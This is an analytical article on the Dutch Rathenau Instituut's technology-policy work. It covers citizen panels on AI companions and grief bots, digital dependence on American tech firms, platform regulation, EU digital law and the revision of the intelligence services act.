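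Participants objected most to relationships with a machine as an end in themselves. After a promotional film for Friend, one pupil called out how sad it was. Several participants had named harmony and empathy as important in friendship, but reconsidered when they imagined a chatbot that agrees with everything. They said real friends sometimes tell you things you do not want to hear. Others pointed to the company behind the chatbot, and one asked whether the chatbot is your partner or a product. Participants feared that people who get used to effortless company will lose the ability to argue, make up, care for someone or grieve. They also wanted to decide while alive whether anyone may turn them into a grief bot, and many liked the idea of a data codicil.

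Some participants made a case for these products. One woman asks ChatGPT for advice when her relationship is going badly, because she has few people to discuss it with. Others valued having a listener that is always available and does not judge, especially with growing staff shortages in care. Most found it acceptable, depending on the situation, for a carer to use Paro, a robotic seal, to calm a partner with dementia, even though its affection is simulated. Some also observed that human relationships are not always equal either.

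The Rathenau Instituut cites research in which some users preferred their virtual conversation partner to "real" friends. The research shows how attractive AI companions can be, but not whether they make people less lonely. The dialogues cannot show this either, because most participants were imagining how other people would use an AI companion, and the institute describes no session specifically for regular users.

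The institute reports the range of views in its panels and notes when a view was widely shared, but it does not report how many people held each one, so the panels do not measure public opinion. A survey of a random sample would give better figures, but many respondents would be judging products they had never thought about. The panels gave people time, information and the chance to change their minds. Participants were often positive at first about AI companions for lonely people, but became more critical as they talked, because they came to think that a chatbot treats the symptom but not the cause.

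It is hard to tell what caused this change. People may have heard better arguments, or they may have gone along with the group. The order of the programme may also have contributed, since participants who have just listed what they value in human relationships are likely to notice what a machine lacks. The institute chose this order to keep people from taking technology as a given, but a panel that began with the experiences of satisfied users might have reached a milder verdict.

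The most widely shared feeling was a lack of control. Participants struggled to describe a future they wanted, and many assumed that digitalisation would continue regardless of their views. By September 2026, the institute had already moved on to the theme of democracy. That month, project leader Willemine Willems gave an interim account in van Trigt's *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (2026), describing much "unease and resistance".

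### The argument from human dignity

Early in 2026, before publishing its report on the first dialogues, the Rathenau Instituut drew on them in a note on digital policy for the incoming cabinet of Rob Jetten. *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* called for extra legal protection and stricter rules for chatbots that simulate human relationships.

Existing laws leave gaps. The GDPR has not stopped companies from collecting intimate data. The Mozilla Foundation found that romantic chatbots placed an average of 2,600 trackers in the first minute of a conversation. The AI Act requires companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, but users of AI companions already know this and still become attached. It is also unclear whether regulators can act against chatbots that constantly flatter their users or keep them hooked.

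The other, more fundamental reason concerns human dignity. In the June report, the Rathenau Instituut follows the legal scholar Britta van Beers in distinguishing two dimensions of dignity. The individual dimension protects people's freedom to run their own lives. On this view, anyone may have an AI companion as long as it handles data carefully, does not mislead its user and gives reliable advice. The collective dimension protects the worth of human beings as such and can limit what people may choose. In biomedicine, it underlies the rule that nobody may make a business out of human tissue.

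The institute wants to give social relationships the same protection as the body. It argues that human relationships rest on reciprocity, real emotion and shared experience, which a machine can only simulate. Even a safe and privacy-friendly companion is meant to imitate human contact and replace it, and a company that sells one turns love, friendship or grief into a product. The institute therefore recommends new rules to limit this trade, tighter enforcement of existing law, and a policy against the loneliness and pressure to perform that make companions attractive. It does not propose a general ban and leaves politicians to decide where the limit should be.

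The comparison with the body is open to dispute, because subscribing to a chatbot takes money, time and some privacy but does not remove part of a person, as selling a kidney does. Most societies also accept much commerce around intimacy, including dating apps and paid therapy. The institute could reply that these services bring people together, whereas a companion replaces them. That reply depends largely on whether companions do replace human contact, and there is little evidence on this so far. Participants asked for research into the long-term effects.

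The institute could also hold that selling feigned affection is undignified whatever its effects. That claim requires no evidence about loneliness or social skills, but it would allow the government to overrule a user who is happier with an AI companion. One participant thought that others should be free to use simulations of the dead if it helped them.

The case for stricter rules on therapy apps and grief bots does not depend on this dispute. The Dutch data protection authority found that such apps often fail to recognise a crisis. The Rathenau Instituut points out that the strict requirements for psychologists, doctors and makers of medical software do not apply to companions, therapy apps or grief bots. No commercial provider can currently prove that talking to a simulation of a dead parent is good for a child's development. Participants wanted providers to test these apps and offer them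 only without a profit motive and under professional guidance, which goes further than the AI Act.

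## Advice on Dutch digital strategy, big tech and EU law

The programme advises on plans and laws that politicians are still debating. Since 2025, much of this advice has been about the government's digital strategy, dependence on American technology companies and the future of EU digital law.

### The Dutch Digitalisation Strategy

In July 2025, the outgoing Schoof cabinet presented the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (NDS), which it had drawn up with provinces, municipalities, water boards and public service agencies. A letter to the Tweede Kamer lists six priorities: cloud services, data, AI, better services for citizens and businesses, the government's resilience and autonomy, and digital skills. Van Marum, the state secretary responsible, argued that public bodies needed to stop working separately.

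The House planned to debate the strategy on 29 September. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Van ‘klantreis’ naar mensenrechten* (From "Customer Journey" to Human Rights), a Message to parliament for that debate, the researchers called the strategy a good foundation but found it vague on urgent social questions. They gave MPs five recommendations:

1. Have the state secretary give priority to fundamental and human rights in the strategy.
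2. Put the reform of digital infrastructure and its business models high on the political agenda.
3. Make sure the government studies the social effects of new technology early and sets limits for its development and use.
4. Check how European bills protect fundamental rights.
5. Reduce dependence on technology companies throughout the public sector, and for more than cloud services.

The title refers to the strategy's aim of improving the citizen's "customer journey", the steps someone takes to get something done with a public body. The institute objected that citizens are more than customers and that the government must also protect their rights. It also criticised the strategy for not discussing the trade in personal data or the online abuse that hits marginalised groups hardest, and blamed these omissions on a narrow view of the government's role.

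This is a fair comment on priorities, but the government was not ignoring these subjects. On the day he presented the strategy, Van Marum also sent the House a letter about enforcement and freedom of expression on online platforms. Good service can also be a matter of rights. In the debate, Vermeer, an MP for the farmers' party BBB, described an older man who nearly gave up on a benefits application before someone at the library helped him.

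According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2025), the official record of the debate, no MP mentioned the institute in an opening speech, although several made points similar to the institute's. Kathmann, of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, said that a speaker at a round table the week before had seen an "empty chair" where digital inclusion and human rights should have been. She asked for a seat on the strategy's advisory council for an organisation such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Van Marum preferred not to change the council, because adding members on his own could upset the agreement between the public bodies, but he promised that it would stay in good contact with such organisations.

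He was just as reluctant to change the strategy itself. He compared it to a lapwing's nest, saying that extra straw can lift it above rising water but pulling out twigs makes it collapse. He also said that the government regulates risks once it is aware of them, whereas the institute wanted it to look for them early.

MPs spent more time on money, authority and American cloud services. The strategy had no budget, and Van Marum said carrying it out could easily cost more than a billion euros. Kathmann and a colleague wanted at least 30 per cent of government data in European clouds by 2029. Van Marum accepted this only as an aim. Ministries would remain responsible for their own use of the cloud.

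A majority of the parties had written their own response to the strategy, *Ons Digitaal Fundament* (Our Digital Foundation), and the Tweede Kamer backed a motion asking the government to use it. In December 2025 the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that he would do so when carrying out the strategy. Another motion, in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2025), called for regular reports on the cost of software licences and on the government's largest IT dependencies. This resembles the institute's suggestion that MPs ask what the government spends on big tech each year, but it is weak evidence that the institute influenced the motion, because Kathmann had repeatedly asked for such figures before.

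### Six ambitions for the Jetten cabinet

Early in 2026, the institute updated its 2021 stocktaking report with the note for the incoming Jetten cabinet. It grouped its advice under six ambitions from the coalition agreement.

| Ambition | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Reduce digital dependence | Set clear goals and change what the government buys |
| A safe and healthy digital environment | Tackle harmful platform design and business models; protect users of AI companions |
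| An inclusive, resilient and respectful democratic process | Make platforms adapt their recommendation algorithms and disclose what they do against interference |
| Digitalisation and sustainability together | Curb the demand for energy and assess all types of data centre |
| Technological innovation for social goals | Judge technology in schools and healthcare by its effect on public values |
| Anticipating new technology | Temper hype, follow concrete uses and tighten the law where necessary, for example on brain data |

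These ambitions overlap. The Rathenau Instituut pointed to Amsterdam, where Microsoft was building a very large data centre despite a national ban on the largest type. Microsoft got around the ban by dividing the centre into three towers, which together will use as much electricity as all the households in Haarlem. The project takes up scarce grid capacity and strengthens an American company's position. The institute suggested giving priority to European data centres, which would help reduce dependence on American companies but would not by itself save electricity.

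### Digital dependence

Digital dependence is reliance on a few, mostly American, technology companies for essential digital services. When the institute wrote its note, the American company Kyndryl was set to take over Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company. Critics feared that the American government might access Dutch data or that someone might block the service. Two American laws, FISA and the CLOUD Act, allow the US government to demand data about people outside the United States, which can include data that an American-owned company keeps on Dutch servers.

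The fear of losing a service had a precedent in the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which moved to another supplier after the United States threatened to cut off its access to Microsoft. The institute also saw a risk that organisations that hand over their digital processes to a large company gradually lose control over their core work.

Politicians broadly agreed that dependence was a problem, but the government's purchases were increasing it. The tax authority, the customs service and the benefits agency had decided to move to Microsoft 365. According to Computable, which the Rathenau Instituut cites, no European alternative was available. The Dutch research organisation TNO had also found a sharp rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it running on American models.

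The institute blamed a gap between policy and practice, and a lack of clear goals. The aim could be a larger market share for European companies, public ownership of some infrastructure, open-source software or stricter conditions for American suppliers. The motive could be security, competitiveness or control over how a digital society works.

This complaint is convincing, because different aims require different purchases. Buying from a large German cloud provider, for example, would reduce a Dutch school's exposure to American law, but the school could become just as dependent on that provider. Without an agreed goal, a purchasing officer has little reason to give up a familiar product, and parliament cannot tell whether the policy has worked.

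The institute's practical advice was to map critical digital infrastructure, look for weak points such as companies that foreign buyers might take over, and check whether the government has the power to intervene. It also wanted an easy-to-use overview of alternatives for organisations that wish to switch. It did not estimate the cost of switching, so its advice is hard to weigh against the rising licence fees that MPs complained about.

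In the Tweede Kamer debate, Buijsse of the liberal party VVD defended a gradual approach. He argued that nobody can become independent overnight when American companies dominate the infrastructure, and wanted to protect personal data and vital infrastructure first. His position fits the institute's advice fairly well and would supply one of the missing priorities.

The strategy called for faster use of AI and less dependence on big tech, but the companies that supply the cloud also own the most widely used AI systems. The Rathenau Instituut warned that speeding up now could deepen the dependence. If the government held back, however, public services would miss the benefits of better AI. The institute wanted the government to use its purchasing power to support alternatives. Several MPs had hopes for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model developed with state support, while Koekkoek of the pro-European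 party Volt warned against relying on it alone and mentioned the French company Mistral.

### Platform design and screen time

The coalition was considering a minimum age of 15 for social media and wanted to reduce unhealthy screen time. The Rathenau Instituut agreed that measures such as banning phones in schools can help, but thought they left the source of the problem in place.

This view rests largely on its report *Inclusief online* (Inclusive Online, 2025), in which the institute found that platforms' business models strongly shape their design. Companies collect and trade personal data and use them to personalise what people see. The longer someone stays, the more advertising the company can sell. Recommendation algorithms therefore select posts that hold people's attention, and these can be hateful or misleading. Limiting teenagers' screen time changes neither the business model nor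 the design, so a teenager allowed an hour a day on an app still gets the same posts during that hour, and adults get no protection.

The institute wanted the government to encourage other business models, such as letting people pay for online services, or contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the page rather than to the reader's past behaviour. Both would need a European restriction or ban on tracking.

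These models would reduce the trade in personal data, but paid services may exclude people with little money, and platforms would not necessarily become less addictive. A company that sells contextual advertising still earns more when people stay longer. The institute's separate proposal to change recommendation algorithms to reward posts that build bridges between people addresses this problem more directly.

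It advised caution about the age limit. It argued that a ban would conflict with children's rights to information and free expression, and that young people from marginalised groups benefit from places online where they can meet others like themselves. Children might also get around the age check easily, while other users might have to identify themselves unnecessarily. A 2025 health ministry guideline, which scientists, parents and young people had helped to write, had also stopped short of a ban.

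These are good reasons for care, but the law already restricts children's freedom in many ways to protect them, so the question is whether the benefit of an age limit would justify the restriction. An age limit might also protect some children during the years European countries would need to agree on tracking.

### EU law and "innovation simplism"

The European Union holds most of the power to regulate platforms. Its main digital laws are the GDPR, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, and the Digital Markets Act limits the power of dominant ones. The institute supports these laws but does not think they are enough, because the trade in personal data has not declined. It wants supervisors to learn more about how recommendation algorithms work so that they can enforce the rules.

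In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify several of these laws. The case for simplification is partly economic. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that Europe had fallen behind in technology and that its rules burdened innovative companies. The Dutch coalition parties drew on his report and wanted to help simplify the GDPR, get more organisations to use AI, and resolve the shortages of space, energy and permits that hinder AI infrastructure. The Commission also expects AI to help hospitals allocate beds, cut administration and improve diagnosis.

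Some members of the Tweede Kamer had already made this case in the September debate. Vermeer said the Netherlands had to earn its money through higher productivity, and that Europe's digital laws made this too difficult. He wanted an Omnibus that would truly reform the AI Act and the GDPR and bring back a risk-based approach. Valize of the radical-right PVV said companies were holding back on AI because they lacked clear rules and feared high fines. He asked the cabinet to argue in Brussels for pausing parts of the AI Act. His earlier motion to relax the act had failed by three votes.

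Kathmann answered that companies wanted to know when they were complying, and did not want politicians to demolish the laws. Vermeer partly agreed. He gave the example of online political advertising, which platforms no longer dared to sell for fear of fines, even though it is legal. He blamed the regulators more than the wording of the law. If he is right, clearer guidance would solve much of the problem without weakening anyone's rights.

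The Rathenau Instituut accepted that the rules might be simplified, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. It thought the Commission's proposal would delay and weaken existing protections as well as simplify them. It was particularly worried about education, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk area, and cited signs that generative AI reduces pupils' critical thinking. This example is not ideal, because the act's high-risk rules for education mainly cover systems that admit, assess or monitor students, not chatbots that pupils use for homework.

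The institute did not go through the proposal article by article, so its readers cannot tell which changes only save paperwork and which remove protection. It did suggest that stricter European limits on tracking could simplify the law, presumably because a ban needs fewer detailed rules than a system of consent.

More broadly, it objected to "innovation simplism", roughly the assumption that more innovation is enough to benefit society. It argued that, besides supporting innovation for the economy, the government has to direct it towards social problems, help society absorb it and regulate its opportunities and risks.

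Healthcare is one of its examples. The Schoof cabinet wanted AI to halve the time care staff spend on administration, to about 20 per cent of their working hours. The institute pointed out that AI can process records faster but does not remove the reason for them, a system in which staff must record and justify everything they do. That is true, but a nurse who saves several hours a week benefits even if the system stays the same. A greater danger may be that managers and insurers ask for more records once each takes less time to produce.

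The institute also cited a review in which researchers found that many studies overestimate the benefits and savings of AI in healthcare. Such evidence becomes outdated quickly as AI improves. The institute also pointed to TNO's 2024 conclusion that the costs and benefits of generative AI in care often fall to different parties, which leaves projects stuck in the pilot phase. This point is likely to stay relevant for longer, because better technology alone will not persuade a hospital to pay for savings that go to someone else.

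### Revising the intelligence services act

Dutch politicians have more control over the Wiv 2017, the law on the country's intelligence services. In August 2026, the Rathenau Instituut published advice on revising it, *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (Security and Fundamental Rights in Balance), for a House debate on 3 September. The researchers noted that the revision was not explicitly on the agenda and that MPs had last received an update in June 2025. They based their advice on the study that the intelligence service AIVD had requested.

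The services want more room to act against growing threats, and successive cabinets have supported them. Supervisors and campaigners fear that giving the services more room will endanger citizens' rights. In its outline for the revision, the government told the Tweede Kamer that ministers and both supervisory bodies agreed that a broad foundation was needed, but that agreement did not settle the main dispute.

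Before the services use an intrusive power, they must show that it is proportionate, which is easier when the threat is greater. The institute accepted that threats had grown but argued that the possible intrusions had grown as well. People share intimate information with chatbots, and smart glasses and devices that measure brain activity can record still more. With AI, the services can search large datasets for signs of a threat, which brings more innocent people to their attention. A greater threat therefore doesn't automatically justify using every new source of data. The present act has no extra safeguards for intimate data or more powerful analysis. The institute wants the new act to include them, though it doesn't say which data should be off limits.

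The TIB reviews the intelligence services' requests before they act, and the CTIVD supervises them during and after an operation. A temporary act, the model for the new law, moves some of the TIB's work to the CTIVD so that more investigations can go ahead. The Rathenau Instituut also objected that by the time the CTIVD finds something unlawful, the services have already violated someone's rights. Later supervision can also take more work, because the supervisor has to search for violations instead of judging a well-defined request.

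The institute saw other ways to save time. According to the TIB, the requests it refused often contained careless mistakes, and it already has faster procedures for urgent cases. Later supervision has one advantage, since nobody can predict exactly what a hacking operation or an automated search will turn up, but this is a reason to add it to prior review rather than to replace prior review with it.

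The hardest choice is how broadly to define the AIVD's task. The service defines extremism by its ideological motive, but ideology often plays a smaller part in newer forms that come from internet subcultures or hostility to institutions. If the AIVD widens its task to cover these, it may end up watching legitimate activists or doing police work, but otherwise it may miss some dangerous people. The institute wants politicians and the public to debate how much insecurity society will accept to protect fundamental rights. It also calls for earlier action on the causes of radicalisation, such as mental health problems, poor economic prospects and extremist material online, because extremists have already radicalised by the time they come to the AIVD's attention.
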